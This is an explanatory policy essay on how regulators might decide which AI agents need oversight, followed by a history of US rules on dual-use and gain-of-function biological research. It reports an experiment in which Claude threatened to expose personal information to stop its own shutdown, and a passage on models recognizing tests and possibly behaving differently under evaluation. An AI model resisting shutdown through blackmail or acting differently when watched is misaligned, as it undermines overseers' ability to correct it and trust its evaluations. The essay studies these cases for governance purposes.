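# Should Oversight of AI Agents Classify Them by Capability, Intended Use or Observed Behavior?

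## Three ways to decide which AI agents need oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools, with limited human supervision. While a chatbot only answers a question, an agent can also search the web, run code, send an email or pay a bill, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Companies sell agents for programming, office work and shopping, and regulators are working out which duties should come with them, such as testing before release, incident reports or human approval of certain actions. Few people would impose all of those duties on every agent, so regulators have to decide which agents each rule covers. They could base that decision on what an agent is able to do, what its provider (the company that puts it on the market) or its user intends it to do, or what it has actually done.

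In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage inventory and turn a profit. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt recount in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Claude found suppliers for specialty drinks and adjusted the stock to its customers' tastes. It also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. Claude was acting as an agent because it ran the business from day to day and set prices itself, whereas a chatbot would have suggested prices for a person to set.

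The term "AI agent" has no settled legal meaning. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that EU law has no separate category for agents, and that the existing rules for AI systems and models apply to them. Chinese regulators issued a definition in May 2026 that covers systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Researchers have had to set their own criteria. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted a product as an agent only if it could, among other things, make at least three tool calls on its own and change things on a computer as well as read them. These criteria, together with tests of prominence and availability, reduced 95 candidates to 30.

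Rules that are unclear about what they cover hurt both companies and the public. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* makes this point about the most advanced AI models, and it applies equally to agents. A company that cannot tell whether a rule applies may pay for compliance that isn't required, or fail to comply when it must and face a penalty. The public gets weaker protection and more lawsuits over what the rule covers.

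### Capability, intended use and behavior

A trigger is the fact that brings a system, item or project under a rule. Triggers based on capability, intended use and observed behavior all exist outside AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group advising the state, gives several examples from American law.

A capability trigger depends on what something can do, measured directly or by a stand-in. One program under the US Clean Air Act requires a permit for chemical plants that could emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, even if they actually emit far less. For AI models, the usual stand-in is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

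An intended-use trigger depends on what the provider or user intends a system to be used for. US law, for example, limits lead to 100 parts per million in any accessible part of a product for children aged 12 and under. A laboratory measures the lead, but the limit applies only because the maker intends the product for children, so it doesn't cover a paperweight made of the same material.

A behavior trigger depends on what a system has been observed doing, in tests or in use. For example, aircraft operators in the United States report incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, but they file no incident report for a flight that lands without trouble, however dangerous the airplane might be in principle.

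Capability and behavior are easy to confuse when the evidence comes from a test. If evaluators tell an agent to break into a server and it succeeds, they learn what it can do. If they give it a filing task in an environment where it can reach the server, and it breaks in without being told to, they also learn what it tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. The same test environment can supply both kinds of evidence, so a rule that refers only to "test results" doesn't make clear whether it classifies agents by capability or behavior.

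Lawmakers can combine these approaches. The EU AI Act, for instance, sorts AI systems mainly by intended purpose and general-purpose models mainly by capability. Lawmakers can also choose a different basis. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers as companies, whatever the model or use. California and New York have passed laws that take a similar approach. Gardhouse and colleagues object that a small company can also build or run a highly capable agent.

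### Four questions for comparing rules

Four questions let us compare rules on germs, computer chips and software, which seem to have little in common. The California Report provides much of the material for answering the questions.

1. When can anyone apply the trigger: before release, at sale, or only after an event? A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Test results have to wait until there is a model to test, and effects on the public until people use it. Timing limits what a rule can demand. It makes little sense to require careful selection of training data from a developer who finds out after release that the rule applied.

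2. Who holds the evidence? Outsiders can sometimes rerun a capability test, but they usually cannot inspect training data. Evidence of purpose sits in contracts, manuals and the user's own head. For agents, public evidence of any kind is thin: Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 agents came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

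3. How can the regulated party avoid the trigger? A developer can look for ways to stay under a numerical threshold, and a seller can rewrite the product description. A company can also leave an incident unreported, and the California Report cites evidence of low reporting rates for vaccine reactions even where the law requires reports. It draws another warning from an AI rule in New York: if companies alone judge whether a rule covers them, hardly any may end up doing anything under it.

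4. Which error does the trigger tend to make, covering the harmless or missing the dangerous? A compute threshold can make both. It brings in a large model that nobody uses for anything risky, and it lets through a smaller one that better training methods have made just as capable. A trigger that waits for an accident rarely bothers the harmless, but it misses every dangerous system until the first accident.

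### Model, system and deployed agent

Before asking those questions about an AI rule, we have to know what the rule covers, because people use "the AI" to mean at least three different things.

A model is a large set of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input such as text into an output. By itself, a language model can write an email but not send it. A system is the model together with the software that makes it usable, including an interface, tools and a scaffold. The scaffold is the program that gives the model its instructions, passes its output to the tools and returns the results to it. The European Commission treats a typical agent as an AI system because it contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface. A deployed agent is a system working for a particular person or organization, with permission to use particular tools, accounts and data.

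In the vending-machine case, Claude was the model, and Claude plus the tools for ordering and pricing made up the system. The deployed agent was that system in one office, with a budget and customers who had learned to haggle. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) expresses the idea as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*): behavior depends on the model, the scaffold and the context, so it can change even when the model stays the same.

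The distinction matters more for agents than for older software because so many agents share a model. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. According to the paper, the rules that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. Two agents with nearly identical models and designs can therefore come under very different rules, and an inspector who examined only the model could not tell them apart.

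Knowledge about an agent is divided in the same way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which the model's developer knows many of its weaknesses but not what people will use it for. The firm that adapts the model to a specific job often has less technical skill, and the business that uses the agent understands the job best but may never hear about the weaknesses. Gardhouse and colleagues add the makers of outside tools, who can be central to what an agent does and who mostly fall outside the EU AI Act's categories. So the answer to the second question, who holds the evidence, is rarely a single party.

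### Why agents strain all three triggers

The first way is to classify agents by capability, but measured capability can depend on the scaffold as well as the model. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks, such as reading files and finding facts on the web. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect; with those runs included and failed ones counted as wrong answers, the gap was 14 points. The weakest scaffold also came with somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the difference. This hardly matters to a regulator, since neither the tools nor the scaffold are part of the model. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not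 support this. The effect varied between models, and for GPT-5.5 the gap on the same tasks was only 6 points.

A scaffold can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistent model rankings were across scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the second figure is very uncertain (roughly 0 to 0.58). The paper recommends testing a model across several scaffolds to evaluate the model itself, and treating the scaffold as part of the system to evaluate what is deployed. A capability rule likewise needs to specify whether it applies to the model or the deployed system.

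An agent's capability can also depend on its permissions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a framework for governing agents, defines an agent's capabilities as the actions it can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. By that definition, an office manager can increase an agent's capabilities in an afternoon by connecting it to the payroll account. This does not change the model, and it can happen long after any pre-release testing.

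Classifying agents by intended use has a different problem, because a declared purpose covers an agent's goal but not the means it will use. The user sets the goal and the agent works out the means, a split that Reed and colleagues describe as goal autonomy and solution autonomy. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude worked inside a simulated company with a broad aim such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It came across emails showing that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information from the same emails unless they called off the shutdown. Researchers built that situation, so it doesn't show how often agents behave this way, but an honest statement of the agent's purpose would not have indicated that it might resort to blackmail.

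A model may have no intended use for its developer to declare. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that general-purpose AI can write children's stories, draft legal documents, help programmers and screen job applicants, and that these uses carry different risks. They conclude that regulators should target particular uses and their effects. That means applying the test for oversight to the deployed agent, where a purpose is at least easier to find, though the product's label can still mislead. Staufer and colleagues chose products for their index by what they could do in practice, "regardless of how they are advertised". They included Claude Code, which Anthropic sells as a programming tool, because it can do general work by writing code.

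An agent's past behavior may not predict what it will do in a new setting, though it seems the most reliable basis for classification because it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast or declaration. When Anthropic repeated its shop experiment with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the results in its own offices were much better. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Two offices are a small sample, but anyone who had cleared the agent based on its record at Anthropic would have been wrong about how it would behave in the newsroom.

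Another weakness of tests before release is that models can often tell them from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* cites measurements of models' internal activity that found signs of this recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. These figures don't show whether the models acted differently as a result. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognize tests, a model may behave well because it has identified a test, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A behavior trigger that counts test results can therefore clear a dangerous agent or catch one that would have done no harm in real use.

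## US rules for dual-use biological research, 2004 to 2024

US officials have spent two decades trying to write a capability trigger for biology. Research is dual use if people can turn it to beneficial or harmful ends. For example, findings about how a virus spreads might help stop an epidemic or help someone start one. Much life-science research is dual use in some remote sense, so officials tried to pick out a much smaller group, dual-use research of concern (DURC), whose results someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. They did this mainly by forecasting what an experiment would produce.

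### From mousepox to bird flu

In 2001 a team of Australian scientists published an experiment with mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice but not people. They had altered the virus to make mice infertile, hoping to control mouse plagues. To their surprise, the altered virus killed mice that would normally have survived it, including some they had vaccinated. Once the result was public, others could wonder whether a similar change would make a virus that infects people deadlier.

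The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) discussed mousepox among other cases. Most people call it the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention separates permitted from prohibited work by its purpose. A country may study a pathogen for peaceful or protective reasons but may not develop a weapon from it. The committee thought this distinction was hard to apply to basic research because the same methods serve both purposes. Some techniques for making live vaccines, for example, also have offensive uses. It concluded that nobody could draw the line between legitimate and dangerous research in advance and in general terms.

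The committee therefore proposed review instead of bans. Seven types of "experiments of concern", such as making an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine ineffective, would need approval from the biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at some 400 US institutions. The committee also recommended a national advisory board on biosecurity, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* describes.

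The government created that board, and in 2007 it published seven categories of its own. They covered research that could:

- make an agent more harmful;
- defeat immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural justification;
- help an agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- help it survive or spread;
- change which hosts it infects;
- make a population more susceptible to it;
- create a new agent or bring back an extinct one.

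All seven describe effects. The reason for the work matters to only one of them, the category on immunity and vaccines.

These categories were only advice when, in 2011, two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 rarely infected people but killed many of those who caught it. Each team had altered the virus so that it could pass between mammals. The altered viruses already existed by the time the advisory board was involved, so the only decision left was how much to publish. In December 2011 the board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Critics of the research feared an accident or deliberate misuse, while its defenders replied that health agencies needed the findings to recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. After seeing revised papers in March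 2012, the board supported publishing both, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6, and they appeared that year.

### The three-step test of 2012

The White House issued its first DURC policy in the same week as the board's second vote. It required federal agencies to screen the research they funded, and it set out a three-step test.

1. Organism. Does the project use one of 15 listed agents and toxins? The list included highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax.

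2. Effect. Can reviewers reasonably anticipate that the project will produce one of seven effects? These closely followed the board's categories.

3. Judgment. Could someone directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat to, for example, public health or national security?

A project counted as DURC only if the answer to all three questions was yes. Anyone who knew which organism a laboratory used could answer the first. The second required a scientific forecast, and the third an opinion about what strangers might do with the results. Because of the list, reviewers did not have to make those harder judgments about thousands of ordinary projects, but they also never considered unlisted organisms.

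The first step would have excluded the mousepox experiment, because mousepox was not on the list. Even if reviewers had considered the experiment beforehand, they would probably have cleared it. The altered virus was more harmful and overcame vaccination, which matched one of the seven effects and probably a second, but the scientists hadn't anticipated either. A rule based on intended use would also have missed the case, because the team's stated purpose, pest control, was true but gave no indication of what the virus would do. To catch this case, a rule would have had to apply when the result came in, regardless of what anyone had intended or predicted.

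### New reviewers in 2014 and 2017

A second policy, in 2014, kept the list and the seven effects but gave research institutions much of the work. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the process in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The scientist identifies research that may qualify, the institution assesses the risk and drafts a plan to reduce it, and the funding agency reviews and approves the plan. The first decision therefore rests with the scientist, who knows the experiment best but also wants to do it.

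The policy covered any institution that received federal money for life sciences and worked with one of the 15 agents, even if a private donor paid for the project. But it wasn't a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) explains that such policies bind institutions through the terms of their grants. The usual penalty is therefore the loss of funding, which doesn't affect a company that takes no federal money.

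In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government also paused funding for some gain-of-function research. Broadly, this term covers any work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause applied only to projects that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. NIH found 21 projects with experiments subject to the pause. Two years later the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need additional oversight.

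In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, replaced the pause with a new policy. It defined a potential pandemic pathogen by its properties rather than by a list of organisms. The pathogen had to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. An "enhanced" one resulted from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. A funding agency had to refer a proposal to an HHS panel if it reasonably anticipated that the project would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. The panel weighed the risks against the benefits and considered whether a safer method could answer the same question, but the agency could ignore its advice. Natural pathogens did not count as enhanced, however dangerous, and the policy also excluded disease surveillance and vaccine production.

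The panel could consider only proposals that agencies sent it, and by September 2022 they had sent three. All three involved influenza and came from one NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Two were projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and NIAID funded both with extra conditions. The researchers behind the third switched to methods that avoided enhanced pathogens.

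Three referrals in almost five years might mean that such research is rare or that agencies read the rule narrowly. GAO could not rule out a narrow reading, because HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials said the criteria were clear enough, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to "err on the side of inclusion".

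### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

One project that NIAID did not refer shows what can happen when a rule relies on a measured result. In 2014, EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies diseases in wildlife, received an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which did part of the research. The fullest account of the oversight is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, a 2023 audit by the inspector general's office at HHS.

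In May 2016 NIAID staff read a progress report and told EcoHealth that the work might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth answered that its hybrid viruses were highly unlikely to cause disease. It also offered to stop all experiments with any hybrid that grew more than a set amount and to inform NIAID immediately. In July NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and adopted this safeguard as a condition. According to GAO, officials used growth as a warning sign because they had little data on how easily these new viruses would spread or how much harm they would do.

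NIAID reviewed the project again under the 2017 policy and again decided not to refer it. NIH officials told GAO that one reason was that nobody had shown these bat viruses could infect people, so they were not potential pandemic pathogens. But the terms for the grant's fifth year, which began in June 2018, kept a limit on viral growth. EcoHealth had to notify NIAID immediately if an experiment produced a virus that grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain. HHS might then need to review further research on that virus.

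EcoHealth's fifth-year report was due at the end of September 2019 but arrived in August 2021, after NIH asked for it. NIH concluded from the report that a virus in the Wuhan experiments had passed the limit and that EcoHealth should have said so at once. EcoHealth disputed this, saying that NIH had misinterpreted the experiment, that its fourth-year report had already described it in 2018, and that NIH had never given a deadline for notification. It blamed the late report on NIH's online system, which it said had locked it out when it tried to file in July 2019.

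The auditors found that EcoHealth had started a report in the system that July, but they found no sign that it had completed the upload or sent a message about technical trouble. They agreed with NIH that mentioning a result in an annual report is not immediate notification. They also criticized NIH for not explaining what "immediate" meant and for taking almost two years to ask for the missing report, although HHS rules gave it 30 days.

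The auditors did not assess whether the virus had passed the limit, a scientific question outside their audit. NIH could not tell whether the two annual reports described the same experiment, and EcoHealth could not get the laboratory's records from Wuhan. NIH does not believe that either experiment was connected to the virus that causes COVID-19. The limit was clear and did not depend on anyone's intentions. It still did not lead to a prompt review, because the evidence was in a laboratory that NIH had no direct relationship with, and the grantee responsible for reporting it would have had to stop its work.

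### What the lists left out

The government's other main tool is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess, use or transfer the dangerous pathogens and toxins on its list. Unlike the DURC policies, it has the force of law, and it applies to private laboratories too. GAO found problems with applying the list to new diseases.

CDC did not add the COVID-19 virus to the select agent list during the pandemic. If it had, laboratories would have had to report each time they identified the virus in a patient's sample, and only staff who had passed a background check could have researched treatments, in registered laboratories. CDC can exempt laboratories in an emergency, but for at most 60 days. Officials therefore left some risky research outside the program rather than cover a huge amount of harmless testing.

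In November 2021 CDC added one narrow group to the program, hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the original SARS virus, after an official at a research institution voluntarily told it about planned work. A year later researchers at Boston University reported a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains, which the program did not cover because it contained nothing from the original SARS virus. The description of this experiment closely resembled that of the hybrids CDC had just decided to regulate, though GAO does not say the experiment was unsafe.

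The 2017 policy also did not cover privately funded research, because it applied only to research that HHS was considering for funding. White House officials could not tell GAO how much work on enhanced pathogens was privately funded, so we can't tell what share of the riskiest research the rules did not cover.

### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the US government issued a single policy to replace those of 2012, 2014 and 2017 (United States Government, 2024). The new policy kept the three-step test but created two categories of research.

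Category 1 was dual-use research of concern (DURC). It now covered all select agents and toxins, 68 by the Congressional Research Service's count, compared with 15 on the old list. The policy also added other pathogens that cause serious or lethal human disease. The seven effects became nine, partly because the policy now listed resistance to treatment and escape from detection separately.

Category 2 replaced the 2017 policy and covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Research was in Category 2 if reviewers expected it to make a pandemic-capable pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, or to bring back an extinct one, and judged that the result might pose a significant threat. The starting organism no longer had to be dangerous to people. Under this rule, NIAID could not have excluded the bat coronavirus work merely because the natural viruses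 had not infected anyone, although it might still have decided that the experiments were unlikely to produce a pandemic pathogen.

For both categories, the scientist made the first assessment, a committee at the institution checked it, and the funding agency checked the committee's decision. Category 2 proposals also went to a panel at the federal department. The policy finally defined "reasonably anticipated" outcomes as those that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". The experts did not need to be confident that an outcome would happen, though one that was possible but highly unlikely did not count.

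The policy did more than earlier versions to address unexpected results. Research qualified if it was likely to produce a listed effect or did produce one, and a scientist who noticed partway through that a project qualified had to halt the work and notify the institution and the funder. EcoHealth had accepted a similar duty as a special condition of one grant. The new duty applied generally but had no numerical threshold like the tenfold limit, so scientists had to recognize for themselves when a result brought their work under the policy. The policy also would not have covered the mousepox experiment, because mousepox was still not a listed agent and does not infect people. For unlisted organisms, the policy only encouraged scientists to stay alert.

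*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who would have to apply these rules. Participants supported the policy's goals but said that words such as "reasonably" and "likely" would lead different institutions to different answers. One pointed out that university scientists change which hosts a microbe can infect "all the time", and feared having to review every strain of *E. coli* on campus. Even though this participant had studied the policy, the fear was probably mistaken, because ordinary laboratory *E. coli* was not on the Category 1 list.

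Participants did not agree on a remedy. Some wanted clearer definitions, but one thought colleagues were already spending too much time on the wording and too little on the policy's intent. Another said people need the guidance that lists provide, but then "things that are outside the list are now automatically okay". The organizers had invited the participants, and the policy was not yet in force, so the workshop is evidence only of what experienced staff expected to go wrong.

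The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that the order directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, and to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, which earlier policies had mostly left alone. Gillum and colleagues write, less exactly, that the order rescinded the policy. Universities had spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, but on May 7 NIH, their largest funder, rescinded its notice on implementing it. By May 9 no other federal agency had told its grantees how it would carry out the order. The replacement policy did not arrive until 2026.

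## The 2026 US policy on high-risk biological research

Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, also suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", work that makes a pathogen more dangerous in certain ways. NIH paused 40 projects. About half of them involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in the journal *Science*. Those projects were still on hold when the White House released the replacement policy on July 28, 2026.

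The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Reviewers could approve risky research under those policies, but the new one bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research altogether. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called this the first explicit prohibition.

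The drafters describe the policy as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The definition of a biological agent now covers any microorganism that can cause disease or other harm in any living thing, as well as toxins and harmful components of microorganisms. Mousepox, which the 2012 and 2024 lists left out, therefore qualifies. But reviewers can no longer rely on the easiest question in the old test, which was what organism the laboratory uses, and much more now depends on how they interpret the definition.

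### Three triggers in one definition

Under the policy, research is dangerous gain-of-function if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or defeating a vaccine, closely follow the advisory board's seven categories from 2007. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life and could in theory threaten all life on Earth.

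"Seeks" is an intended-use trigger because it depends on what the scientist is trying to produce, which an agency can usually find in the research proposal before it spends any money. The H5N1 teams of 2011 would have met it, because they were trying to make bird flu pass between mammals. The trigger applies even if the experiment is unlikely to work. It also applies to scientists who mean no harm, such as those who want to make a virus more transmissible in order to prepare for an epidemic.

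"Achieves" is a behavior trigger because it depends on what the organism does in the laboratory, regardless of what anyone planned or predicted. It suits surprises like the mousepox result, but nobody can apply it until the altered organism exists, and the laboratory's staff are the first to know what it does.

The phrase "has a substantial risk of achieving" is a trigger based on foreseeable results. It comes closest to a capability trigger because reviewers have to judge what an experiment could produce. It covers a scientist who hopes for a harmless result but uses a method likely to give a dangerous one. EcoHealth Alliance's 2016 assurance to NIAID was a similar forecast about an experiment's results.

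Because "or" joins the three verbs, any one of them is enough. A project with modest stated aims can still qualify if its forecast is alarming, and so can a project with a reassuring forecast if its actual result is alarming. The drawback is that the rule can also cover a project by mistake in three ways. Only the second condition, on consequences, narrows the definition, because a project must meet that condition too.

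That condition is loose. The policy defines significant negative societal consequences as "substantially negative" effects on, for example, public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in a farm commodity, but it sets no minimum number of patients or dollars. It also counts information hazards, which are dangers from what others could learn. Otherwise, the mousepox result might not have met the condition, because the virus doesn't infect people. A footnote directs reviewers to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm. The scientist's larger purpose can therefore count in a project's favor, though the policy doesn't explain how much benefit would outweigh a given risk.

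### How likely is too likely?

The policy's second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and have serious consequences. The government may fund this research only after a federal review body has considered whether it is prohibited. Whether a project is refused or reviewed therefore depends on whether it poses a substantial risk of one of these outcomes or only the potential for one.

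The 2026 policy distinguishes between an outcome that "has the potential" to occur and one that poses a "substantial risk", but it defines only the first term. An outcome "has the potential" to occur if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". This is nearly the same test that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated" outcomes, and both exclude highly unlikely outcomes.

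Suppose a virologist puts the chance of a more transmissible strain at 3%. One committee might call that highly unlikely and let the project through. Another might call it non-trivial and ask for a review. A third might call it a substantial risk because the possible result is a pandemic, and people often use "risk" to cover severity as well as probability. All three could defend their reading from the policy's text. The policy also doesn't specify how many experts must share an expectation, or what happens when they disagree.

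Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, has a more basic objection, 虎嗅网 reports: researchers can't always predict what an experiment will show, which is why they run it. Her objection applies to forecasting a project's results, but not to identifying its purpose or its actual results, because a scientist usually knows what a project is for and can observe what it has produced.

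### From the scientist's signature to the audit

The process starts with the scientist leading the project, as it did under the earlier policies. Before applying for federal money, the scientist must decide whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and confirm the answer in writing. Scientists across the life sciences must make this attestation, including those who have never worked with a pathogen. An official at the institution then certifies that the application is truthful.

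If the answer may be yes, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyze the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they also write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. The agency also checks the attestations and looks for projects that scientists and institutions have missed.

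Potentially dangerous proposals then go to an independent third-party review body that serves the whole government. Its members are to include experts in microbiology, medicine, biosecurity and law enforcement. It should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 days for an expedited review in an emergency or a case critical to national security.

Funding agencies set up the review body, whose members can include government officials, and still decide on funding after receiving its recommendation. Bhattacharya's statement in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work is therefore only partly true. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have gone further by creating an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk research, according to GAO.

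The new body should still see more than the HHS panel of 2017, which depended on referrals. Agencies must give it scientists' attestations, including those in which the scientist answered no. It must also name its members and report publicly each year. GAO had found that HHS did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public.

The review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations a year, which could be a very large number. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could comply without auditing any. An audit might show that a scientist misread the definition or misdescribed the experiment, but it could not reveal a surprising result that nobody has obtained yet.

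### When a result changes the answer

Scientists must keep evaluating their projects after receiving funding. If a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The 2024 policy contained a similar duty. The new policy sets a clear deadline but, unlike the EcoHealth grant, does not specify a measurement that starts the 24 hours.

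An institution or scientist who breaks the rules may lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies may also hold the institution responsible for a scientist's violation. Grant terms must make compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money through false statements.

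The U.S. Government policy lists penalties for "failure to recognize and report unanticipated" dangerous research, so an honest scientist who misses the significance of a result could in principle lose funding. That gives laboratories a strong reason to watch their results closely. It also makes the vague parts of the definition a more serious problem, because the person who has to interpret them may be penalized for getting them wrong.

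### What the policy does not reach

The prohibition works through federal funding. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must also evaluate its privately funded projects and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous ones once a year, but the policy only encourages it to stop them. A company that takes no federal money has no duty to evaluate or report its projects, although ignoring the policy may hurt its chances of getting federal grants or contracts later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

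For research abroad, the policy restricts funding based on where the work happens and who does it, regardless of the organism or experiment. It bars federal funding for any life-science research in a "country of concern", and for research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. The government needs lists of these countries, institutions and people to apply the rule, so the policy has added such lists even though it dropped the list of pathogens.

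The policy also exempts purely computational research, unless the project involves an entity of concern. Scientists may use federal money to develop biological software or even to design new biological agents on a computer. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a designed organism that would meet the definition. An AI agent that only produced designs would therefore fall outside the prohibition, no matter how dangerous the designs were.

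The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, a month before the policy came out, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed a request for lawmakers to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening would add a check at roughly the point where the policy starts to apply, when someone tries to turn a design into a physical organism.

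### Arguments over clarity, deterrence and preparedness

Supporters present the policy as stricter and simpler. On a web page with the same title as the policy, ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, calls it a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. HHS argues that oversight should follow the potential consequences of research "rather than a limited list of pathogens". The mousepox experiment and the Boston University hybrid support that argument, because lists did not cover them.

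The claim of clarity is much weaker. The government has combined several policies into one document, but the central terms still call for judgment. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism carries particular weight because he supports the goal. Frequent changes have not helped researchers either. In *Fauci hearing fact-check*, Gounder counts six rewrites of the gain-of-function definition in thirteen years.

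Gronvall told Reardon that she thinks the policy is intended "to put a chill" on infectious-disease research of all kinds. That intention is hard to prove, but the penalties do give scientists an incentive to avoid such research. Declaring a borderline project means extra paperwork and perhaps three months of review, while failing to declare it risks five years without federal funding. The cautious choice is therefore to declare too much or pick another topic. Supporters could answer that agencies referred only three projects under the 2017 policy, so some pressure toward caution was overdue.

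The projects paused in 2025 are the best available evidence that officials may interpret the rules too broadly. Some studied tuberculosis, which scientists don't usually expect to cause a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without working directly with the pathogens. But NIH paused this research under the executive order, before the new policy existed, and the review body might still clear much of it.

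The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down some of the research categories would "impede our ability as a nation" to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The policy allows work on essential medical products, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, because a vaccine may depend on earlier basic research that nobody could yet call a medical product.

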